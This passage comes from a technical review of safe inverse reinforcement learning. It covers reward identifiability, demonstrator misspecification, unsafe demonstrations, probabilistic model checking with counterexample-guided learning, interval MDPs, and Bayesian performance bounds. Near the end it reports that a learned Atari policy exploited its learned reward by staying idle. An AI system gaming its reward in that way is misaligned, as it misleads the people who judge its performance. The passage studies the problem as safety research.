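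Restricting the reward to a set of features can remove this ambiguity. The demonstrations determine the reward exactly if no combination of those features can reproduce reward shaping or a constraint cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour check this condition with a matrix built from the features, the transition probabilities and the constraint costs.

The check was tested on a 36-cell grid with limits on how often the agent could visit two groups of cells. The learner received the expert's exact long-run behaviour, so there was no sampling error. The limits were then removed to measure how far the policy from each learned reward fell short of the best value. The shortfall was practically zero with one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, which passes the check, and 0.0017 with one for every cell, which fails it. When the learner ignored the limits during inference, the shortfalls were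 0.29 and 0.59, respectively.

A reward can also have too few features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a reward learned without the limits needs enough features to account for them implicitly. When the original limits still applied, rewards learned without them fell short by 0.10 with 20 features and by 0.01 with 36. An engineer therefore needs enough features to describe the hazard, but each extra one makes the reward harder to identify.

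### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between how people behave and how the method assumes they behave. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for a learned reward to remain correct despite it, again assuming unlimited data and an unchanged environment.

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the ranking of policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
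|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Softmax | Wrong β | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum entropy | Wrong α | No simple description |

A wrong β or α only rescales the reward. If a demonstrator makes choices with β = 10 and the method assumes β = 1, the learned reward is ten times too large but ranks policies correctly. However, if an engineer adds a fixed crash penalty to the learned reward, that penalty must also be ten times larger, so one sufficient for the true reward may be too small.

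Errors in the transition probabilities are more serious. Suppose an engineer knows that getting round the bend is worth 1 and wants to infer the penalty for sliding off. The drivers' choices show that going fast is worth 0 on average. With the correct 10% chance of sliding, the inferred penalty is 9. If the method assumes a 20% chance, the inferred penalty is only 4. On a damp road where the chance is 30%, going fast is worth −2 under the true reward and going slowly is worth −1, so the car should go slowly. Under the learned reward, going fast is worth −0.5, so the car goes fast.

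The same error arises if the driver, rather than the method, has the wrong probability. A driver who believes the chance is 5% goes fast more often, and a method that uses the correct 10% again infers a penalty of 4. IRL therefore requires information about both the road and the demonstrator's beliefs about it.

Skalse and Abate prove that for all three models, an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor γ rules out any guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one on their distance scale. The discount result matters in practice because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to tell which γ a demonstrator used.

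Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have large effects. If a driver chooses left 50.01% of the time, a slight sampling error can reverse the apparent preference. Requiring a minimum reward size does not help, since shaping can make a reward large without strengthening the preference.

The proofs allow any reward. Some of the negative results no longer hold if the reward has a restricted form, such as depending only on the state and action, but this helps only if the true reward has that form too. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which misspecified models caused large errors but reducing the misspecification reduced the errors.

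### How people actually choose

People depart from all three models. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than exponentially and give losses more weight than gains. People also plan only a limited distance ahead.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of limited planning in two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway and scored more points the faster they drove. The paper compared a standard IRL method, which assumes softmax choices and unlimited foresight, with one whose planning depth varies with the situation.

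On held-out scenarios, the standard method's top prediction matched the person's action 54.9% of the time in the crossing task and 62.9% in the highway task. Variable foresight raised these figures to 64.7% and 71.8%. The two methods inferred broadly consistent rewards, so the improvement is clearer evidence against the standard model of planning than against the rewards inferred with it. However, the data cannot fully separate reward from planning because, as Kim and colleagues note, different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

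Limited attention can also mislead IRL. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who does not attend to everything on the road. The researchers fitted a reward together with a discount rate and two kinds of random choice. Even the best fit was much noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They looked for a scenario where this would happen, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

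The assumption that demonstrations are safe does not hold for ordinary traffic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into logic, checked recorded traffic against them, and found that drivers broke them to varying degrees. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022) found frequent departures from the speed limit in data from Waymo, a self-driving car company. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings of city intersections, includes labels for drivers who run red lights, cross solid lines and possibly drive the wrong way. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) argues that copying human driving is not always desirable, because human error causes most road deaths.

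When a driver occasionally breaks a rule, even without crashing, IRL learns a finite penalty for breaking it instead of a ban. Suppose a softmax driver with β = 1 runs a red light at one opportunity in 1,000. IRL then assigns stopping a reward 6.9 points higher than driving through. If urgency adds another 7 points to driving through, a planner that maximises the learned reward runs the light.

Discarding the unsafe demonstrations can introduce a different error. If an engineer removes every run in which a car slid off the road at a bend, all the fast drivers left in the data got round it safely. A method that learns transition probabilities from those data estimates the probability of sliding off as zero, which leaves the penalty for sliding off undetermined.

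### States that nobody demonstrated

Careful drivers provide little data about dangerous situations. If every demonstrator starts braking at least 50 m from the wall, nobody shows what to do when the car is 35 m away and hasn't started braking. A learner that makes a small mistake can end up in that situation, where it is more likely to make another.

This makes errors compound. Suppose a learner that copies actions makes a mistake with probability ε per step in familiar states and never recovers from it. Over T steps, it spends up to about εT²/2 steps off course on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 steps, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately after each mistake.

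With a learned reward, the vehicle can plan a route back, but only if the reward is right in unfamiliar states, where it comes from extrapolating the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with enough demonstrations the learned policy is close to a maximum-entropy expert's, but they average the difference between the two policies over the states the expert visits. If the expert spends 0.1% of the time near the wall, a policy that always does the opposite there adds only 0.002 to this average, which can be as high as 2. The bound does not restrict the policy at all in states the expert never visits.

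### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

One remedy is to observe the same demonstrator under different dynamics. In the bend example, dry-road demonstrations could not separate the reward for getting round from the penalty for sliding off. Observing the driver on the wet road, where the chance of sliding is 50%, gives a second equation, and the two together give the correct values of 1 for getting round and −9 for sliding off.

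The roads have to differ enough, however. If the chance of sliding on the second road is 11% instead of 50%, the driver goes fast 71% of the time, compared with 73% on the dry road. If sampling error makes the 71% look like 73%, the inferred penalty for sliding off is zero. On the wet road, where the chance of sliding is 50%, an error of the same size in the estimated value of going fast changes the inferred penalty only from 9 to about 8.8.

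*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises this point. The reward changes that demonstrations in one environment cannot detect form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane. The angles between two such subspaces measure how different the environments are. The smallest angle is always zero, because demonstrations cannot detect a constant added to the reward in any environment. A reward learned from both environments transfers better to new ones when the second-smallest angle is larger. A yes-or-no test of whether the subspaces share anything besides the constant is not enough, because it treats an 11% road and a 50% road alike.

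In active IRL, the learner chooses what to observe next instead of accepting whatever demonstrations are available. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same geometry to this setting. A reward learned from very different environments can transfer broadly, while one learned from similar environments is guaranteed to transfer only between them. For a car, this favours demonstrations on a skid pad or in a simulator over more hours on dry roads.

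Another option is normalisation, which uses something the engineer already knows about the reward to select one candidate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces a method of this kind called GenPQR. It starts from the fact that the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

always explains a maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy π. This reward contains nothing beyond the demonstrator's habits, but it is enough to compare policies as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. For use under new dynamics, GenPQR requires a known value for some average of the rewards in every state:

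Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here μ is a chosen set of weights on the actions and g is the known value. The simplest version fixes the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing. Exactly one reward then fits both this condition and the demonstrations. GenPQR finds it by estimating the policy and solving a linear equation. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the special case in which some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state.

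The inferred reward is correct only if the normalisation is. Assuming zero reward for holding speed may be reasonable on an open road, but not one metre from a wall. If the true reward penalises holding speed there, a method that assumes zero will instead infer a reward for braking to account for the driver's behaviour. The two reward functions lead to the same behaviour on the original road but can lead to different behaviour on a new one.

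GenPQR's theory also requires the demonstrator to take every action with positive probability in every state. A driver who would never steer into a pedestrian violates this condition, since that action has zero probability and its logarithm is minus infinity. No finite penalty makes a maximum-entropy policy exactly safe, so if the driver never takes a dangerous action, increasing the penalty always improves the fit slightly. The penalty the algorithm returns then depends on when training stops or on a cap on the weights, neither of which is evidence about the driver.

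## Exhaustive checking of the policy a learned reward produces

Demonstrations leave much of a reward undetermined, so an engineer may prefer to certify the policy instead. If the model of the vehicle and its surroundings has finitely many states, probabilistic model checking can calculate how likely the policy is to break the safety limit, taking every possible run into account. This probability is precise for the model, but it is right for the real vehicle only if the model matches the vehicle and its surroundings.

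### How the calculation works

The software checks the Markov chain that the fixed policy produces. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a staircase to reach a lift. Under its policy, it moves from the corridor to the landing with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in the corridor. From the landing, it reaches the lift with probability 0.8, returns to the corridor with probability 0.1 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.1.

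Let x_k(s) be the probability of falling within k steps from state s. It is always 1 on the stairs and 0 at the lift, where the run ends. In the corridor and on the landing, x_0 is 0, and each later value follows from the one before:

x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x_{k−1}(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. From the landing, the robot falls within one step with probability 0.1, so from the corridor it falls within two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Repeating the calculation gives 10.8% for four steps, and the figure approaches 11.1% as the number of steps grows. The calculation includes rare runs in which the robot drifts back and forth many times, which a simulation might never produce.

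Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the first algorithms for the technique to the 1980s and describe its use on airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft. They note that the analysis can take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low. The result also depends on numerical precision. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) use the model checker Storm to compute the best achievable chance of winning a children's board game. They get 63.1% at Storm's default precision of 10⁻⁶ and 58.2% at a precision of 0.1. An engineer who wants to verify a limit of one failure in a billion runs therefore needs a much finer setting than the default.

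### Stating the limit in temporal logic

Model checkers need the limit in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The requirement "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most 20%" becomes

P≤0.2 [ true U^≤64 unsafe ]

The operator U means "until": the condition on its left must hold until the condition on its right comes true. Since "true" always holds, this formula only asks whether the run reaches an unsafe state in time. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives an example with a condition on both sides:

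P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ]

This requires a probability of at least 99% that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. A robot that never moves could satisfy the first formula but not the second.

For a hard constraint, the permitted probability is zero, so it matters only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The software searches for any chain of possible transitions from the starting state to an unsafe one. The robot by the staircase fails this test whether its chance of slipping is 10% or one in a billion.

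### One policy, all policies or one reward

A model checker can also compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, without fixing a particular policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) found that, in a model of sepsis treatment, the best policy gives patients an 87.5% chance of survival and the worst gives 63.3%. If even the worst policy for a vehicle met its safety limit, every reward would be safe in that model. The range is usually too wide for this to help, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out that such bounds do not describe the trained policy.

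A claim about a particular reward falls between these extremes. To check it, an engineer could delete every action that is not optimal under the learned reward and compute the highest violation probability among the policies that remain. This would cover every optimal policy for that reward, including any that another planner might choose when actions tie. Zhou and Li's *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, the main study combining model checking with IRL, checks one policy at a time.

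### A learned policy that is less safe than the expert

Zhou and Li start with a robot crossing an 8 by 8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. At each step it can stay or move to an adjacent cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random. Some cells are unsafe. The reward has four features, which measure closeness to the two best and the two worst cells.

The expert follows an optimal policy for the true reward, but the model checker finds that this policy enters the unsafe region within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, partly because of the random moves. Zhou and Li then gave Abbeel and Ng's method 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering the unsafe region. The learned policy enters it with probability 82.6%. The learned reward is high near the goal but almost the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours.

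The 10,000 demonstrations can't be a random sample of the expert's runs. In a random sample, about 2,460 would have entered the unsafe region, and the chance that none would is 0.754^10,000, or about 1 in 10^1,226. Someone must have selected the safe runs or generated them in another way. This fits Zhou and Li's remark that human experts tend to demonstrate only successes. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the data omit failures, but not how safe the learned policy would have been with a representative sample, whose feature averages would have included the unsafe runs.

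### Learning from counterexamples

Zhou and Li's remedy is counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, or CEGAL. When a candidate policy fails the safety check, the algorithm generates examples of the policy's failures and uses them to adjust the reward. A number k between 0 and 1 sets the balance between imitating the expert (k = 1) and avoiding the failures (k = 0).

1. The engineer supplies an initial policy that meets the safety limit, such as staying in the starting cell. If it is already close enough to the expert, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it becomes the first entry in a list of safe policies, and k starts at 1 with a lower bound of 0.
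2. The learner produces a first candidate with Abbeel and Ng's method.
3. The model checker computes the candidate's probability of reaching an unsafe state.
4. If the candidate meets the limit and its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the algorithm returns it. If it meets the limit but is further away, it joins the list of safe policies. The current k becomes the new lower bound, and k goes back to 1.
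5. If the candidate breaks the limit, another program produces a counterexample, and k moves towards its lower bound. In the experiments it moved halfway each time. If k is already within a small tolerance σ of the bound, the algorithm stops and returns the safe policy closest to the expert.
6. The learner chooses new reward weights, computes the optimal policy for them and returns to step 3.

A counterexample is a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit, preferably the smallest such set. For the robot by the staircase and a limit of 5%, the path from the corridor to the landing and down the stairs is enough, because it has probability 9%. If the limit is 10%, the counterexample needs two more paths. In one, the robot first waits a step in the corridor (0.9%), and in the other it drifts back from the landing once before it falls (0.81%).

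In step 6, the learner looks for weights w, of bounded size, that make the smallest value of this expression as large as possible:

w · [ k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_cex) ]

Here μ_E is the expert's feature expectations, μ_cex is those of a counterexample, and π and π′ are any policies on the safe list. The term multiplied by k favours features that the expert accumulates more of than the safe policies do. The other term penalises features typical of the unsafe paths in the counterexamples, which show failures the expert never demonstrated. With k = 1, the expression reduces to Abbeel and Ng's original one.

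Zhou and Li prove that if the initial policy meets the limit, the policy the algorithm returns also meets it and has feature expectations at least as close to the expert's as those of the initial policy. The algorithm can only return a policy that has passed the check, either as the latest candidate or as a member of the safe list. The list includes the initial policy, so its closest member can't be further from the expert than the initial policy is. If the algorithm returns a new candidate instead, that candidate is closer to the expert than the initial policy, because it is within ε of the expert and the initial policy was not.

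This proof does not require the learned reward to be correct. The guarantee comes entirely from the check, so it applies to the returned policy. In the worst case, the algorithm returns the initial policy and the robot stays in its starting cell.

Zhou and Li also prove that the algorithm terminates, but with their settings, the lower bound on k could, in the worst case, rise as many as 200,000 times before it does. They stopped their experiments after at most 50 rounds.

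### Safety against performance

On the grid, CEGAL produced a policy with a 19.0% chance of entering the unsafe region when the limit was 20%, and one with a 4.2% chance when the limit was 5%. Both policies are safer than the expert. The reward learned under the 20% limit gives the unsafe cells low values, as the true reward does.

Zhou and Li also tested two standard control problems, with 2,000 safe demonstrations for each. In the cart-pole problem, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The cart violates the safety rule if the pole leans more than 20° to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side.

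| Cart-pole policy | Probability of violation | Average steps upright |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |
| CEGAL, 30% limit | 17.2% | 121 |
| CEGAL, 25% limit | 9.3% | 136 |
| CEGAL, 20% limit | 17.2% | 122 |
| CEGAL, 15% limit | 6.9% | 118 |
| CEGAL, 10% limit | 7.2% | 136 |
| CEGAL, 5% limit | 0.04% | 83 |

In the mountain-car problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gather enough speed to reach the top on the right. It has 66 steps to get there, and the expert needs 40 on average. The safety rule limits the car's speed near both edges.

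| Mountain-car policy | Probability of violation | Average steps to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 69.2% | 54 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | Never arrives |
| CEGAL, 60% limit | 43.4% | 57 |
| CEGAL, 50% limit | 47.2% | 55 |
| CEGAL, 40% limit | 29.3% | 61 |
| CEGAL, 30% limit | 18.9% | 64 |
| CEGAL, 20% limit | 4.9% | Never arrives |

Every CEGAL policy met its limit. In the mountain-car problem, the car needed only one more step with a moderate limit of 50% than with Abbeel and Ng's method. Strict limits reduced performance much more. With a 5% limit, the pole stayed up only half as long as with Abbeel and Ng's method, and with a 20% limit, the car never reached the top.

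Tightening the limit does not always make the policy safer. The cart-pole policy for a 20% limit is less safe than the one for a 25% limit, and the one for a 5% limit is more than 100 times safer than it needs to be. The algorithm searches for a policy that meets the limit and resembles the expert, but it does not guarantee finding the best one, so another policy may balance the pole for longer within the 5% limit.

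### A bound on probability, and a list that someone has to write

Only the two safest possible policies have a violation probability of 0.0%, and neither does its task. One lets the pole fall and the other leaves the car at the bottom of the valley. No useful policy in these experiments therefore satisfies a hard constraint. The bound on the grid also applies only to a single run of 64 steps. A robot that made ten such runs with the 4.2% policy would have a 35% chance of entering the unsafe region at least once.

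Model checking can handle stricter requirements if the model allows a safe solution. Gross's study of weight-space programming includes a taxi with a limited fuel tank on a 5 by 5 grid. The taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. The required probability is 1:

P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ]

The model's state includes the fuel level because checking a resource limit requires tracking the resource. The test accepted any probability within 0.0001 of 1 to allow for numerical error. Searching for reachable unsafe states instead would not need this tolerance.

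Both formulas depend on a correct list of unsafe states. In the cart-pole problem, the rule forbids a leaning pole only when the cart is off-centre, so a pole that falls over in the middle counts as safe. The safest policy exploits this gap. In the grid problem, the demonstrations did not reveal the unsafe cells, and the method worked because Zhou and Li had marked them in advance. CEGAL takes the safety limit from the engineer's list and learns the rest of the task from the demonstrations.

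### State explosion

Zhou and Li measured how long each round takes on larger grids.

| States | Find the policy | Find its feature expectations | Check the policy | Find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 1.39 s | 0.014 s |
| 256 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 1.43 s | 0.014 s |
| 1,024 | 0.07 s | 0.08 s | 3.12 s | 0.035 s |
| 4,096 | 6.52 s | 25.88 s | 22.88 s | 1.59 s |

At 4,096 states, a round takes about 57 seconds, and 50 rounds take 47 minutes. The checking time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. A model that describes two cars by their positions in two dimensions, speeds and headings has eight variables. With only 20 levels for each, it has 25.6 billion states.

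Additional agents and resources also enlarge the state space. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends Zhou and Li's method to several agents and tests it with two agents on a grid. Two robots on an 8 by 8 grid have 4,096 joint positions, as many as one robot on a 64 by 64 grid. In Gross's taxi problem, the fuel level, passenger and job count turn a grid of 25 cells into a model with 8,560 states, and a third job raises this to 16,496.

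Symbolic methods can help by storing a compact description of the transitions instead of listing each one. In the board game that Volk and colleagues analyse, a diagram with 946 nodes represents 44,954 transitions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that symbolic methods have handled models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10^10 states. These methods work best on models with a regular structure, which a learned policy may not have.

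Another approach is to build only the states that the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (2022) introduced a tool that connects reinforcement learning to Storm, and later versions of the tool take this approach. Starting from the initial state, the tool looks up the policy's action at each state and adds only the states that action can lead to. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports that building the whole MDP runs out of memory sooner. The reduction depends on the problem. In the sepsis model, fixing the policy cut the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045, but all 717 states remained reachable.

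Gross's taxi study uses this tool in a loop that resembles CEGAL. A large language model writes the weights of a small neural network, Storm checks the resulting policy, and the language model revises the weights if the check fails. All six runs with the fuel requirement produced a policy that met it. In one run, an intermediate revision raised the share of states where the policy chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. The remaining 1.6% is at most about 110 states, but a policy that always passes through one of them can fail every time. The language model fixed the policy after one round of feedback from Storm.

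This is a warning for any method that judges a learned policy by how often it matches an expert. The study also shows that a certificate for a policy may not hold when the policy is given another job. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and gave them a third. Four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0.

### Errors in the checked model

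Zhou and Li knew the exact transition probabilities only for the grid. They built the models for the cart-pole and mountain-car problems from sampled data because they treated the true dynamics as unknown. The violation probabilities in both tables describe these constructed models, while the performance figures come from 5,000 runs in the original simulators. They do not report how often the policies broke the safety rule in those runs, a figure that would have tested the models.

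Small differences between the model and the real system can add up over a run. Suppose the two have a 0.001 probability of behaving differently at each step. Over the 200 steps of a cart-pole run, they behave alike throughout with a probability of at least 0.999^200, or about 82%. In the worst case, the true violation probability could therefore be up to 18 percentage points higher than the calculated 0.04%. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a safety filter for reinforcement learning, bounds this kind of gap between a learned model and the true system over a fixed number of steps.

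The result can be sensitive to the assumed probabilities. When Volk and colleagues allowed the probability of each side of the die in their board game to differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 43% to 80%. This uncertainty mattered much more than the players' strategy.

Gross's sepsis model shows the same problem with real data. Its transition probabilities come from about 17,000 patient records, and its 717 states group patients whose conditions differ. A trained policy achieved the best possible survival probability in this model, 87.5%. In 93.4% of states, the policy relied most on the fluid dose from the previous four hours rather than on the patient's current condition. Gross warns that the policy may not work outside the model, which reflects hospital practice between 2001 and 2012.

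Such a mismatch can go unnoticed because the model checker analyzes only a model of the system. *COOL-MC* explicitly assumes no formal relation between a policy's training environment and the model used to check the policy, so an engineer has to establish that relation separately.

### Checking a range of models at once

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value, and the checker assumes the worst combination within the bounds. Suppose the robot on the landing reaches the lift with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and drifting back and falling each have a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. In the worst case, drifting back and falling each have probability 0.15. The robot then eventually falls 17.6% of the time instead of 11.1%, so a policy that seemed to meet a 15% limit no longer meets it.

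The worst case is easy to find one state at a time. The algorithm gives every outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes until each reaches its upper bound. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. The method computes a policy that is optimal in the worst case, but the same calculation can check an existing policy. Intervals can also account for grouping continuous positions and speeds into cells, if they are wide enough to cover every point in a cell.

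The intervals usually come from data. A typical method samples the system, computes confidence intervals, checks the model, and collects more samples if the answer is too imprecise. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that most earlier methods of this kind have invalid proofs, because they keep sampling until the result looks precise enough but use intervals that are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The paper uses intervals that are valid for all sample sizes simultaneously, and its tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

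Sampling cannot prove that a policy satisfies a hard constraint without further assumptions. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples. Kueffner and colleagues point out that finite data can never rule out an unseen transition unless we already know which transitions are possible or how small a nonzero probability can be.

Bahmani and colleagues note that checking is much simpler when no transition's probability interval includes both zero and positive values. They also note that models from reinforcement learning naturally have this property, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But if a model treats unobserved transitions as impossible, a vehicle that never crashed during sampling can't crash in the model. For a hard constraint, an engineer therefore has to use knowledge of the physics to list the possible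 outcomes.

Other methods address changes in the environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn an interval MDP for each of several sampled environments, which could be roads with different grip. They derive a single guarantee, at a stated confidence level, for new environments from the same distribution. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) learns models whose transition probabilities depend on parameters, and computes policies robust to the uncertainty that remains after sampling.

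A policy can also be certified without a guaranteed model of the whole system. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) computes a policy from part of the data and tests it on the remaining trajectories. If the policy fails on any of them, the method adds a failed trajectory to the training part and computes a new policy. It stops when the policy meets the specification on every remaining trajectory, then uses the data to bound the probability of a violation.

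## Statistical bounds from demonstrations and trials

Model checking covers every possible run, but only in a model that someone has to build. Statistical bounds use samples instead and hold with a stated confidence. Sampling reward functions that fit the demonstrations can bound how much reward a policy loses, while sampling runs of the policy can bound how often it violates a constraint. A safety claim needs a bound on violations, which a bound on lost reward rarely provides.

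### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives every candidate reward a probability instead of selecting one. It starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any demonstrations, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s, b))

The posterior comes from a product over the state-action pairs in the demonstrations D. Each factor is the probability that a softmax demonstrator with reward R would take the action shown.

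Suppose β = 1 and the hazard penalty on the first of the two maps is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The demonstrator would take the safe route 41% of the time if the penalty is 0.5 and 73% of the time if it is 2. After five safe choices, the probability that the penalty is 2 rises from 50% to 95%.

If the two candidate penalties are 10 and 1,000, the demonstrator takes the safe route more than 99.9% of the time either way. A hundred safe choices then raise the probability of the larger penalty only from 50% to 50.7%, so for severe hazards the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

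### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to bound a policy's loss. This is the difference between the best achievable value under the demonstrator's true reward and the value of the policy under that reward. Doubling a reward doubles every loss, so they fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1. Their prior is uniform over such weights. The method has four steps:

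1. Draw N rewards from the posterior with a random walk. Each step proposes a small change to the weights, solves the MDP for the new weights, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well they explain the demonstrations.
2. For each sampled reward R_i, compute the policy's loss, Z_i = V*(R_i) − V(π, R_i), where V* is the best achievable value.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
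4. Return the k-th loss in the sorted list, where k = ⌈ Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉.

Here α is the chosen quantile, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st loss. (An exact binomial calculation gives the 962nd.)

The 950th loss, the natural estimate of the 95% quantile (known in finance as the value at risk), would fall below the true quantile about half the time, because a random sample often contains too few large losses. The extra 11 places allow for this.

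The two 95% figures therefore mean different things. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, and more computing can raise it. The quantile excludes the worst 5% of the posterior, and reducing the losses there requires more demonstrations or a more informative prior rather than more computing.

### Tests on grids and a simulated highway

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's method in 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight types of terrain. The 95% bound averaged 0.94 with one demonstration, 0.25 with five, and 0.13 with nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases.

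An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which uses no prior, would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With one demonstration it gives 142.59, which is useless because no policy on these grids can lose more than 20 (rewards lie between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9).

The newer bound is tighter because it relies on stronger assumptions, and the test suited them. Brown and Niekum used optimal demonstrators and drew the true rewards at random from the same set of weights as the prior. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. With β set to 50, a value suited to a much more reliable demonstrator, the bound was often below the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds.

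In the highway test, the only data were 100 steps of collision-free driving with random lane changes. The table compares the bound with a simpler one, which is the largest difference between the policy's and the demonstration's totals for any single feature.

| Policy | Average collisions | 95% bound on loss | Feature-difference bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
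| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-difference bound ranks the safe driver last, because that driver keeps to the right lane while the demonstrator used all the lanes. The sampled bound ranks all three policies correctly. But the policy that averages 13.65 collisions has a bound only 0.24 higher than the collision-free policy's, so an engineer who accepted any policy with a bound below 1.1 would accept both.

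### Faster sampling from preferences

Step 1 solves an MDP for every proposed reward, which is too slow for large problems. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by using rankings of demonstrations. If R(τ) is the total reward of a run τ, the probability that a person prefers run j to run i is

exp(β R(τ_j)) / [ exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j)) ]

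To evaluate this, the program only has to add up rewards along recorded runs. A pretrained, frozen neural network supplies the features, so the program computes each run's feature totals once and reuses them for every sample. On Atari games, a laptop sampled 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes, while standard Bayesian IRL needed more than ten hours to sample one.

The method then computes the policy's value under each sampled reward and takes the 5% quantile as a lower bound. In the shooting game Beam Rider, this exposed a policy that exploited the learned reward by doing nothing. Small rewards at each of the game's 99,994 steps gave the idle policy a mean predicted value of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best real player tested. The idle policy's lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player.

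The results for Breakout, a brick-breaking game, were less reassuring. The idle policy had a bound of 1.0, better than the 0.5 of a weak policy that did play. The best policy, which scored 401 points, had the worst bound, −370. Brown and colleagues suggest that this policy reached bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the data could not rule out that hitting them was bad. After they added one ranked run from each of these two policies, the bounds changed to −13.5 for the idle policy and 289 for the best one. A safe policy can therefore get a poor bound because the demonstrations don't cover what it does.

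### Planning for the worst rewards

The posterior can also guide the choice of policy. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a demonstration shows that red cells are worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy for the most likely reward crosses some red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time to reduce the 99% bound, and the resulting policy avoids red cells because they could be much worse.

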